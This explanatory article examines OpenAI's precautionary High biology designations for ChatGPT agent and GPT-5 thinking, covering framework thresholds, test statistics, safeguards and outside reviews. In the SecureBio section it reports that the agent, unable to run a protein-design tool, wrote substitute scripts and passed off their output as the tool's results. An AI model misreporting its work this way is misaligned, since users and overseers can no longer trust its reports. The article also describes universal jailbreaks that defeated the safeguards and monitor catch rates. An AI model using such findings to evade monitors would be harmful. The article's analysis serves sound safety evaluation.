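# Precautionary High capability designations for AI models whose danger is unproven

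## How OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, tests its strongest AI models before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass casualties. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches a level called "High capability." In the summer of 2025, OpenAI applied this requirement to two models without having found that either had reached that level. The first was ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card* of 17 July, the safety report accompanying the model, OpenAI said it would treat the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system met the company's definition of High. It did the same with GPT-5 thinking in August.

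In a precautionary designation, a developer treats a model as having reached a capability threshold and applies the required safeguards, without having found that the model reached it. To judge such a designation, a reader needs to know what the threshold is and how much a test can show about whether a model has reached it.

### The framework and its thresholds

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025 with version 2, which governed the decisions of that summer. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that might lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research).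 A capability joins the list only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Measurable" means that OpenAI can build tests that closely follow the potential for harm. In the cases of 2025, such tests existed but did not settle whether the models were dangerous.

Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI explains in its public summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Version 1 of the framework also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped because they had played no part in its decisions.

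| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating entire operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a high-level goal alone |
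| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

### The High threshold for biology, clause by clause

A model has High biological capability if it can give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance", relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats".

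The words "can give" in the definition refer to what a model is able to do, regardless of what it would do for an ordinary user. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, often called a helpful-only model, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available at the time. A model that declines every dangerous request may still have High capability. OpenAI considers its refusals later, as a safeguard.

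*Meaningful counterfactual assistance.* Help is counterfactual if the person could not have done as well without it. A model that recites a page of a textbook to someone who owns the textbook has assisted them, but not counterfactually. The usual measure is novice uplift, which is how much better a person with basic training does a task with the model than with other available tools. OpenAI does not put a number on how much better counts as "meaningful". Suppose five in a hundred novices would complete a task with a library and a search engine, and eight in a hundred would complete it with the model. Two reviewers might disagree about whether the three extra successes are meaningful, and both could cite the definition.

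OpenAI compares a new model with the tools available in 2021, which included search engines, journals and online manuals but not ChatGPT, released in late 2022. This baseline is fixed, so a new model does not fall below High merely because the previous year's chatbots were already nearly as helpful. (OpenAI deals with other companies' models in a separate clause, on marginal risk.) The fixed baseline also makes the threshold harder to test as time passes, because an experimenter in 2025 who wants a control group with 2021 tools has to block access to much of the ordinary internet.

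OpenAI uses "novice" to mean "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". This excludes people with no training as well as experts, who might gain little from the same help. OpenAI does not specify how much training counts as basic.

To meet the "enables them to create" condition, the model must help the novice all the way to a finished threat, not just leave them better informed. No company can ethically test this to completion, so OpenAI relies on what it calls proxies, which test whether the model supplies sensitive information across the stages of the process, troubleshoots laboratory work, and uses relevant tools. Most of the doubt in the 2025 cases comes from not knowing whether a novice would actually succeed with the help of a model that scores well on these proxies.

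The High threshold covers known threats, so a model can meet it without inventing anything. New agents fall under the Critical threshold. High covers both chemical and biological threats, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for the whole category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

### What each threshold triggers

A High rating in biology requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model outside the company, and to protect the model itself with security controls such as restricted access, constant monitoring and independent audits. For every plausible route to harm, the misuse safeguards must support at least one of three claims: that users cannot get dangerous help from the model because it refuses and withstands attempts to trick it (robustness), that monitoring would catch abusers before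 they did unacceptable damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI collects these arguments in a Safeguards Report, which must show that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

The requirements that come with a High rating vary by capability. In cybersecurity, the rating adds safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own, which OpenAI must have in place before using the model internally on a large scale. In self-improvement, it requires only security controls.

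At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place earlier, during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In April 2025 the company had not yet worked out what safeguards would be adequate at that level, and it committed to halting further development of any such model until it had. A mistaken High designation therefore leads to some refused questions for users and some expense and delay for OpenAI, while a mistaken Critical designation could stop a research program.

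### The decisions open to the reviewers

Before a launch OpenAI runs a set of automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score that the company has fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI's own leaders from across the company. The framework gives three examples of what the group can do next:

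- It can determine that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards.
- It can determine that the model has not crossed the threshold, if the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, and recommend no further action.
- It can ask for deeper research, such as probing by human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluations, if it needs more evidence.

The list does not include treating a model as High without finding that it is. OpenAI did not break its own rules by doing so, because it introduces the list with the words "can include" and the group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, and a board committee can review it. But Version 2 has no rules on how much doubt justifies a precautionary designation or what would end one. The option still has an obvious practical attraction, because a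 company whose safeguards are ready can designate the model High and launch it without waiting for more research to settle the question.

The closest the text comes to a precautionary High designation is a promise to prepare. If a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, OpenAI will start to work on safeguards even before a formal determination, but it does not promise to apply them at that point. OpenAI went further for Critical, the higher threshold. It called for additional safeguards during development for models that have reached that level "or are forecasted to reach" it, so a forecast alone is enough to require them.

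OpenAI has since described the missing option in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The document mentions that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", even without direct evidence of a crossing. This statement gives a past practice as an example of a safety margin. It does not commit OpenAI to doing the same again, and it covers only one of the reasons a developer might give for a precautionary designation. When it released the new document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

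Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The same day, OpenAI promised to "evolve" it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated a model Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 framework, Version 2. OpenAI had written in that version that it expected to update the text before any model reached Critical. No new version appears among the posts of 7 October to 9 November 2026 on OpenAI's *Safety* page. In November, the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, still applied High and Critical to the same three categories. Version 2 therefore seems to have remained in force into late 2026, with no provision for precautionary designations.

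### When the evidence does not settle the question

The three listed outcomes don't cover models that are not clearly on one side of a threshold. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the indicative threshold is 60. One model solves 75. Allowing for chance in the choice of tasks, its true success rate probably lies between about 66 and 84 percent (a 95 percent uncertainty interval), so the test shows that it is above the threshold. Another model solves 40, with an interval from 30 to 50, so it is below. A third solves 58, but its interval runs from 48 to 68, which includes the threshold, so the test does not show which side it is on.

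This last model scored 58 percent, but the test has not shown whether its true success rate is above or below the 60 percent line. A model with a true success rate of 65 percent would score 58 or lower a little under one time in ten. Adding tasks would narrow the interval only slowly. With 1,000 tasks and the same rate of success, it would still run from 55 to 61 percent.

Even that understates the problem, because the interval measures only the uncertainty from which tasks happened to be drawn. The capability threshold concerns novices and finished weapons, and adding more test questions will not show how closely a score tracks those. OpenAI also regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. In its 2026 governance document, it acknowledges that some of its tests can help rule out a capability, meaning show to a stated standard that the model is below the threshold,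 but that passing them does not establish that the model has crossed it. As models improve and begin to pass these tests, the developer loses its evidence that they are below the threshold without gaining evidence that they are above it.

What the developer loses along with that evidence is an argument. An inability argument holds that a model is safe to deploy because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. It can be set out in three steps:

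1. A user could cause the harm through this model only if the model had a certain capability.
2. The model does not have that capability.
3. So releasing the model, even with no safeguards, does not create the risk.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the developer cannot claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Failing to find the capability supports that claim only if the search would probably have detected it. Inconclusive evidence doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it is too weak to do harm. The developer can test further, or it can make a precautionary designation and base its safety argument on its safeguards instead.

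The legal concepts of burden of proof and standard of proof help distinguish the disputes discussed later. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears this burden, so a jury left in doubt must acquit. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts generally accept a claim that is more likely true than not.

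OpenAI settled neither explicitly in version 2. It wrote that a determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", but didn't say how confident that judgment must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review of the new version, similarly criticizes the safeguards sections for generally leaving out the level of assurance, and concludes that the document isn't much of a commitment.

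### The months before July 2025

When OpenAI published version 2, it wrote that its "models' own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Even without any safeguards, it said, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. But it also said it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science", and that these systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. This was a forecast about AI systems in general rather than a finding about a particular model. OpenAI had been more specific in its system cards for deep research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, and for the reasoning model o3, where it warned that its models were close to the High threshold in biology.

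OpenAI (2025) published the o3 card with the model on 16 April, one day after the framework, and it was the first card under version 2. By June the company was openly preparing for its models to reach the High threshold in biology. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) recalls that as the models approached that threshold, the company publicly set out how it was strengthening safeguards, widening its testing, working with outside experts and adding security controls. Version 2 calls for such preparation when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. When ChatGPT agent was ready for release in July, OpenAI could therefore choose to apply safeguards it had already been building, without waiting for proof that the system needed them.

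## ChatGPT agent, July 2025: High because small gains add up

ChatGPT agent combined two earlier OpenAI products: deep research, and Operator, which controls a web browser by looking at the screen and clicking. It belongs to the same family of models as o3, which OpenAI had judged in April to be below High. In one paragraph of the July system card, OpenAI justified treating the new system differently by pointing to the trend in its models' capabilities.

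### The argument step by step

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is this:

1. OpenAI's previous models were "already on the cusp of High capability classification."
2. ChatGPT agent is an incremental improvement on those models.
3. Increases in capability that each look minor can together carry a model across the High threshold.
4. When a model may have crossed the threshold in this way, the responsible course is to apply the safeguards without waiting for definitive evidence.
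5. So OpenAI should treat ChatGPT agent as High now.

Test results can support or undermine the claims about earlier models and about the improvement. The claim that small gains add up is partly logical, but it also makes the biological assumption that these gains can be added together. The fourth premise is a policy, so no experiment could confirm or refute it.

OpenAI barely argued for its precautionary policy in the system card. It had done so a month earlier in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), where it called it unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before settling on safeguards. A company could agree with that and still wait for a clear test result. But OpenAI conceded in the same post that its capability assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. If the tests may never give a clear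 result, a company that insists on one could still be waiting when an attack happens.

OpenAI's staff defended the policy more directly. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, quoted Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who said the company could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought "it would have been deeply irresponsible to release this model without comprehensive mitigations". Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, likewise said OpenAI had no definitive evidence and had activated the safeguards anyway.

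Press coverage did not always keep this caution. Nolan's article said the High classification meant that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which OpenAI said it had not established. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) was closer to the card, reporting that OpenAI was treating the model as High because it could potentially give such help.

### How long OpenAI had been "on the cusp"

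In February 2025, five months before ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote in the deep research card that several biology tests showed its models to be on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and that it expected them to cross the threshold "in the near future." It rated deep research "medium" under the first version of the framework. OpenAI repeated those sentences almost word for word in the o3 card in April, under version 2. Neither card gives the scores that would have counted as reaching High, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the threshold either model was.

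In June OpenAI wrote more definitely that it expected upcoming models to reach High, while o3 remained below. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company expected this of "some of the successors of our o3". OpenAI had forecast the conclusion a month before it published the evidence. The conclusion could still be right, and a forecast based on a steady trend is some evidence for it, but it is unclear how much the July results contributed.

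### How much better the agent was than o3

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own, which it had also used on o3, and the biosecurity organization SecureBio ran further checks. The table gives the main results, along with the human scores OpenAI used for comparison. A "consensus" score is what experts achieve together.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Compared with o3 | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
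| Long written answers on five stages of creating a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with browsing was also above 20% at every stage | None given |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 multiple-choice questions | Above the human average | No higher than earlier models | Average 40% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols, 108 open-ended questions | Below 42% | Highest of the models tested | Median expert 42%, consensus 54% |
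| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | Between 63% and 80% | o3 fell in the same range | 80th-percentile PhD 63%, consensus 80% |
| World-Class Biology, 10 questions that depend on literature search | 4 correct | 1.5 correct on average | Not applicable |

ChatGPT agent showed no gain on the virology questions. Every model OpenAI plotted beat the human average, including GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI never treated as High. Beating that average is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached the High threshold.

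The agent scored between the two expert scores on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers learn from experience and rarely write down. It beat the 80th-percentile PhD score, which is higher than the scores of four in five of the PhD-level experts who took the test. That is impressive, but o3 had also done it.

That leaves the protocol questions as the only one of OpenAI's own tests on which the agent clearly came first. For each question, the test writers put a serious error into a published laboratory procedure, described the failed result, and asked for the fix. Nineteen PhD scientists with laboratory experience provided the human scores. In April OpenAI had reported 43 percent for a version of o3 with browsing and no refusals, just above the median expert. In July it gave the same version a lower score because it had done more to remove contamination, which occurs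 when a browsing model finds the answer online instead of working it out. The correction was proper, but it moved o3 from above the median expert to below with no change in the model. Scores also depend on which questions happened to be chosen, and with 108 of them a score near 40 percent is uncertain by about nine points either way, though a comparison of two models on the same questions is more precise. OpenAI acknowledged that its published error bars omit this uncertainty, since they reflect only how a model's answers vary when it tries the same questions again.

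*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* by the research institute Epoch AI raises a broader doubt about such tests. It counts about half of OpenAI's biological evaluations as benchmarks, meaning sets of closed questions with automatic grading. It finds that models quickly reach top scores on such benchmarks and that the implications for real risk are uncertain. OpenAI had noted in April that scores on its long-answer test were close to the maximum.

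SecureBio's checks show more about what had changed. Eight of its staff used a helpful-only version of the agent and put it at roughly the level of o3 on tasks that gain little from finding and combining many sources. The check included 15 questions from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test that o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten attempts, and the agent failed those too. The test could have shown an improvement over o3 in virology, since a year later SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gave a much newer OpenAI model only about 54 percent on it.

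SecureBio also tested the agent on two smaller sets of questions, about human pathogens and molecular biology, and it scored lower than o3. These scores are weak evidence of the agent's ability, because the product changed during the testing and began to answer after a single short burst of reasoning, without its usual long series of searches and calculations.

The agent did better on ten questions from World-Class Biology, SecureBio's hardest test, getting four right where o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If the agent had been no better than o3, it would have scored four or more at most about one time in twenty, so the difference is probably real. But there were only ten questions, and SecureBio picked ones whose answers lie in a single publication or have to be assembled from several, which the agent was supposed to be especially good at finding. The published count also compares the agent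 with o3, not with deep research, which OpenAI had released in February for this kind of searching.

Other SecureBio results were mixed. The agent had an almost perfect record on a DNA fragment design task and partly succeeded on a simulated pathogen acquisition task, getting past an error that had commonly stopped earlier models. When it failed to run a specialist protein-design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. Two virologists who probed it for about ten hours found that it cited obscure publications more accurately than earlier models and could handle a complex, multi-part request in one go. SecureBio concluded that the agent's ability to retrieve and combine sources gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities" useful to a malicious actor.

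That conclusion fits poorly with OpenAI's description of the model as an incremental improvement. OpenAI argued that many small steps had brought the model near the High threshold, but its own tests provide little evidence of small, steady gains on laboratory questions. They provide better evidence of a new ability to search and combine sources, and OpenAI could have justified High treatment on that basis instead.

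### What experts and novices made of it

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. Its answers to requests for information or troubleshooting were, on average, at the level of a subject matter expert. It did worse at carrying out tasks with tools, partly because of technical faults. Barak's remark in Nolan's article that without safeguards the agent could "offer advice closer to a subject matter expert" fits the ratings for information but omits the weaker results with tools.

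A High rating depends on what a novice could do with such advice, and the experts were more reserved about that. They thought that graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would gain most, because they already have laboratory experience and judgment. An undergraduate with some knowledge of biology, who would probably count as a novice under OpenAI's definition, would still need practical skills. The model also got details wrong in ways that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. Yet the experts saw a real threat if a resourceful novice was willing to persist. Their views could support placing the model on either side of the threshold. The 7.7 rating doesn't show how much the model improved on o3 either, because OpenAI published no rating of o3 by the same people on the same tasks.

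The card does contain a controlled experiment with novices, though OpenAI placed it among the tests of its safeguards. The participants were contractors trained in science or engineering fields other than biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes of 10 to 15 long-answer questions, one on abrin, a plant toxin, and one on anthrax. They could use search engines and other resources but no language model for one quiz, and also had ChatGPT agent for the other.

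| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at 0.6 standard deviations. It then tested whether the agent's benefit exceeded that size and obtained p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. These high p-values are fair evidence against a large effect, not just a failure to find one. If the true benefit had been exactly 0.6 standard deviations, about 95 in 100 studies like the one on abrin would have shown a bigger benefit than this one did.

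It is much weaker evidence against a moderate benefit. If the groups are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15 on the abrin quiz, and from a loss of 13 to a gain of 11 on anthrax. Both intervals include a ten-point gain, which might or might not count as "meaningful".

More basically, the study cannot settle whether the model was High because the novices used a pre-release version of the ordinary product, not the helpful-only model. If they gained little, that could be because the model refused to help, not because it lacked the capability. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have had to give another group of novices the helpful-only model. Later in the card, OpenAI described the study as showing that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", but the study cannot support that claim because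 it was designed to detect only a large effect.

### What the argument from accumulation proves

Suppose that High begins at 60 on some scale of real capability, that a test can measure a model to within 5 points, and that five successive models have real capabilities of 50, 53, 56, 59 and 62. A reviewer who compares each model with its predecessor never finds a clear improvement, because each gain of 3 points is smaller than the test's error. If the reviewer therefore gives each model the same rating as its predecessor, the fifth model is rated below High although its real capability is 62. The sorites paradox has the same pattern, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something that isn't a heap.

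OpenAI's argument is a good reason not to rate a model below High just because it performs about the same as o3 and o3 was below High. That inference is bad when o3 was close to the threshold. Yet OpenAI drew a very similar inference about cybersecurity in the same card, writing that the agent's results were comparable to o3's and "likewise below our High capability threshold." The two judgments are consistent only if o3 was near the threshold in biology and well short of it in cybersecurity. The case for treating the two areas differently therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the earlier models were on the cusp in biology, and OpenAI published no measure of how close they were.

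The argument cannot show that ChatGPT agent was the model that crossed the threshold. OpenAI was careful to write only that steps like these "can" move a model across it. In the example above, someone who knew only that each step was small and that the models were getting close could not tell the fourth model from the fifth. A defender of OpenAI would reply that nobody needs to identify the crossing, because the chance of already being past it has become too high to ignore. That is reasonable, but it depends on how high a chance is too high, and OpenAI did not give a figure.

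The same reasoning would have covered o3. In February OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of the High threshold. In April it released o3, which it said could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known threat. By the figures of the time, one version of o3 beat the median expert on protocol questions. OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future." Each premise that it used in July was already available, with about as much support, yet its Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 was below High. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the system card published on the blog AI Lab Watch a week after the launch, agreed that the agent might have dangerous capabilities but argued that OpenAI had never ruled them out for o3 either. The review pointed out that o3 had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that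 OpenAI "has never explained why it thinks o3 doesn't provide meaningful uplift." Neither the post nor its copy on the forum LessWrong includes a reply from OpenAI.

The difference may be because OpenAI's safeguards were further along in July. OpenAI did not give this reason for the agent, though it gave a broadly similar one for GPT-5 thinking a month later. OpenAI had already given o3 a monitor that could block its answers on biology, and in a simulation this monitor caught all but 4 of 309 unsafe conversations that testers had collected. But o3 did not have the Safeguards Report that comes with a High rating. The designation therefore affected whether OpenAI had to show that its safeguards were good enough more than whether it had safeguards at all.

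Another objection is that such gains do not add up, because creating a biological threat takes a series of steps and failing at any one means failing altogether. Suppose a novice has an 80 percent chance of finding the right information, an 80 percent chance of planning the work correctly, and a 5 percent chance of carrying it out in the laboratory. The overall chance of success is about 3 percent. A model that raises the chances for information and planning to 95 percent each raises the overall chance to only 4.5 percent, whereas one that raises the laboratory chance from 5 to 20 percent raises it to almost 13. Small gains therefore add up to crossing the High threshold if they help with the step that holds novices back. The agent's clearest gains were in finding and combining literature, while the seven experts thought inexperienced users would still lack laboratory skill and judgment.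 The protocol test comes closer to measuring these, and on it the agent outscored the other models but stayed below the median expert.

This objection does not invalidate the designation, because nobody knows the real figures for each step. A model that helps a novice understand why an experiment failed might also raise the chance of success in the laboratory. Barak, also quoted by Nolan, said that biological security relies more on a scarcity of "knowledge and lab skills" than nuclear security does, because biological materials are easier to obtain. Of the two, he claimed that the agent could narrow the gap in knowledge.

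### The safeguards and how outsiders judged them

OpenAI relied on several layers of protection. It trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to avoid detailed, actionable help on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast classifier checked all the agent's traffic for biological content and passed any it found to a second, slower model, which judged whether the user could safely see the answer. Automated systems and human reviewers looked for abusive accounts, which OpenAI could ban and in extreme cases report to the police. The company also paid outside researchers to find universal jailbreaks, single techniques that defeat the protections across many questions, and set up a team to fix any that were discovered. It restricted access to the model's weights, the files needed to run a stolen copy. It also planned a less restricted version for vetted biologists.

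Two of these layers have published scores. On difficult prompts that specialists wrote to defeat it, the model alone responded safely 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 77.9 percent for o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI did not treat as High. The second-stage monitor caught 83.8 percent of dangerous content in a separate set of hard examples. If the two layers failed independently, about 2 in 100 such prompts would get past both. That assumption is generous, because an attacker can look for a technique that beats both. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched them all. The testing group FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing. It warned that the heavy reliance on monitoring the model's reasoning could be a single point of failure, but judged the agent more resistant than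 comparable models.

A month before the launch, Heidecke had described a much stricter standard. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported him saying that the company needed "near perfection" in detecting harmful use and that even one failure in 100,000 would not be good enough. The published scores cannot show whether OpenAI met that standard, since they come from deliberately hard examples and leave out human review and bans. OpenAI justified the remaining risk by arguing that causing harm would take weeks or months of persistent questioning, which would give it time to notice and act. To test that process, it sent two days of its own testers' traffic through the review system, and staff caught and banned every tester active in that period.

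AI Lab Watch found this only partly convincing. It called OpenAI's safeguards "load-bearing" for the first time, because the company no longer relied on arguing that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. It considered the protections moderately robust. It thought the weakest assumption was that users could not keep jailbreaking the system, and it expected banned users to return with other accounts, though OpenAI says it takes measures against that. It also complained that outsiders could not tell which test results would worry OpenAI, or whether the company claimed to meet its own High standard for security. Even so, it rated OpenAI's work as similar in quality to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and better than every other AI company's.

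The biosecurity program of NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, responded much more favorably. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* praised OpenAI for classifying the system as High "even without definitive evidence of risk" and presented this as a model for other developers. She asked how well the protections would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for special access, and how quickly it could detect and stop a malicious user. Unlike Teran, AI Lab Watch asked whether the tests supported the classification, and it complained that OpenAI might have applied the precaution too late.

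The newsletter Transformer, quoted by Semafor, raised the political objection that if AI may pose a serious biological risk without safeguards, humanity is "relying on the good graces of AI companies" to apply them. In July 2025 the precaution did depend on OpenAI's choice, since the company's framework did not require it.

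## GPT-5 thinking, August 2025: High to be ready for later models

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. GPT-5 is a set of models behind one interface. A fast model answers most questions, and a router sends harder ones to GPT-5 thinking, which replaced o3 and reasons at length before it replies. OpenAI again treated the model as High in biology and chemistry without having found that it reached that level. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives two different reasons for this decision, one in the introduction and one in the section on biological tests.

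### The two explanations side by side

| | Introduction | Section on biological tests |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice | None that is definitive | None that is definitive |
| Where the model stands | Not stated | It "remains on the cusp of being able to reach this capability" |
| Reason for treating it as High | "we have chosen to take a precautionary approach" | "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates to gpt-5-thinking" |
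| Comparison with ChatGPT agent | The decision is similar | Not mentioned |

In the introduction, OpenAI says it did not know whether the model it was releasing had the dangerous capability and chose to act as if it did. In the later section, its main reason is to be ready for versions it had not yet released. The word "primarily" leaves room for both reasons but ranks readiness first. Someone who read only the introduction would think the August decision was made for the same reason as July's.

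OpenAI was also more definite about the model's position in August than it had been about ChatGPT agent's in July. In July it had put ChatGPT agent's predecessors on the cusp and argued that small further gains can take a model across the threshold. In August it put GPT-5 thinking itself on the cusp, which ordinarily means not across yet. The phrase "no definitive evidence" could describe a model well past the threshold whose ability the tests had missed, but "remains on the cusp" could not. Still, OpenAI did not conclude that the model was below High. It called the model "near the High threshold" and for that reason also ran its biology tests on GPT-5 thinking pro, a setting that uses extra computation to make parallel attempts at an answer. The designation covers that setting too.

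### The readiness argument

OpenAI gave the second reason in one sentence. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. GPT-5 thinking is close to the High threshold.
2. OpenAI will update the model, and the updates may make it more capable.
3. So an update may carry it across the threshold.
4. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that has crossed.
5. A company gets such safeguards working properly by running them before it needs them.
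6. So OpenAI should treat GPT-5 thinking as High now.

The first two premises are OpenAI's own, and the fourth comes from the Preparedness Framework. The fifth is a guess at what "organizational readiness" means, since OpenAI did not explain the phrase. Unlike the July argument, this one doesn't depend on the current model having crossed any threshold.

A remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave independent reason to expect more capable models. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the release on LessWrong, quotes him saying that the company "can release much, much smarter models, and we will". He was explaining that OpenAI had built GPT-5 to be useful and affordable for a very large number of people. He meant new releases, while the card refers to updates of an existing model, but his remark makes the second premise easy to accept.

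One might object to the fifth premise. If the framework already has OpenAI prepare safeguards ahead of time, why also apply them early and call the model High?

Treating GPT-5 as High may have given OpenAI practice with a problem that ChatGPT agent had not raised. GPT-5 was the first model treated as High that OpenAI offered through its API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. OpenAI may not know who a developer's users are, so when dangerous questions arrive, it has to work out whether they come from the developer or from one of the developer's many customers. OpenAI introduced a field in which developers can label each end user, so that it can block one person without cutting off the whole product. It reserved the right to revoke the access of developers who saw repeated harmful requests and declined to use the field. It also had to screen output for customers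 whose contracts forbid it to keep any record of what the model generated. These arrangements depend on the cooperation of outside companies, and OpenAI probably could not have tested them without a live model.

The designation also required OpenAI to produce a Safeguards Report and undergo a review by the Safety Advisory Group, and the accompanying tests found faults. Nineteen testers with biology PhDs spent about 380 hours attacking the API version and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of those reports contained information of practical use to a weapons developer, but that its monitor would have blocked it. The UK AI Security Institute, which had seen non-public details of the safeguards, found one attack that evaded every layer, and OpenAI was still fixing that vulnerability when it published the card. These results are reasonable support for the fifth premise,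 because OpenAI learned of the weakness while the model was, by the company's own account, still only on the cusp.

### SecureBio's comparison with o3

SecureBio ran five sets of biology questions ten times each on GPT-5 thinking. The table, from OpenAI's card, gives the average percentage scores for the ordinary models and their helpful-only versions. Most scores varied by one to three points from run to run.

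| Test | GPT-5 thinking, helpful-only | o3, helpful-only | GPT-5 thinking, ordinary | o3, ordinary | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text only | 40.6 | 40.4 | 46.0 | 44.8 | None given |
| Virology, full test | 37.7 | None given | 41.4 | 42.0 | 22.6 |
| Human pathogens | 42.9 | 46.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 30.8 |
| Molecular biology | 48.2 | 41.1 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 32.4 |
| World-Class Biology | 46.6 | 47.3 | 47.6 | 44.1 | None given |

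The models comfortably beat the human experts, even though each expert answered a subset of questions tailored to them. This result doesn't distinguish GPT-5 thinking from o3, because o3 also beat the experts, as did Grok 4, from the rival company xAI.

The table shows a large gap in molecular biology, where the helpful-only GPT-5 thinking scored seven points above the helpful-only o3. The gap seems to come from the helpful-only o3's low score rather than from progress in GPT-5, since the ordinary o3 scored 49.2, slightly above both versions of GPT-5 thinking.

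On human pathogens, both helpful-only versions scored 11 or 12 points below the ordinary models. SecureBio saw few or no refusals on these question sets, so removing refusals could do little to raise the ordinary models' scores. The training that removed the refusals may also have removed some of the models' knowledge. This makes it harder to show that a model is below High, because on some of these tests the helpful-only version's score understates what the model can do.

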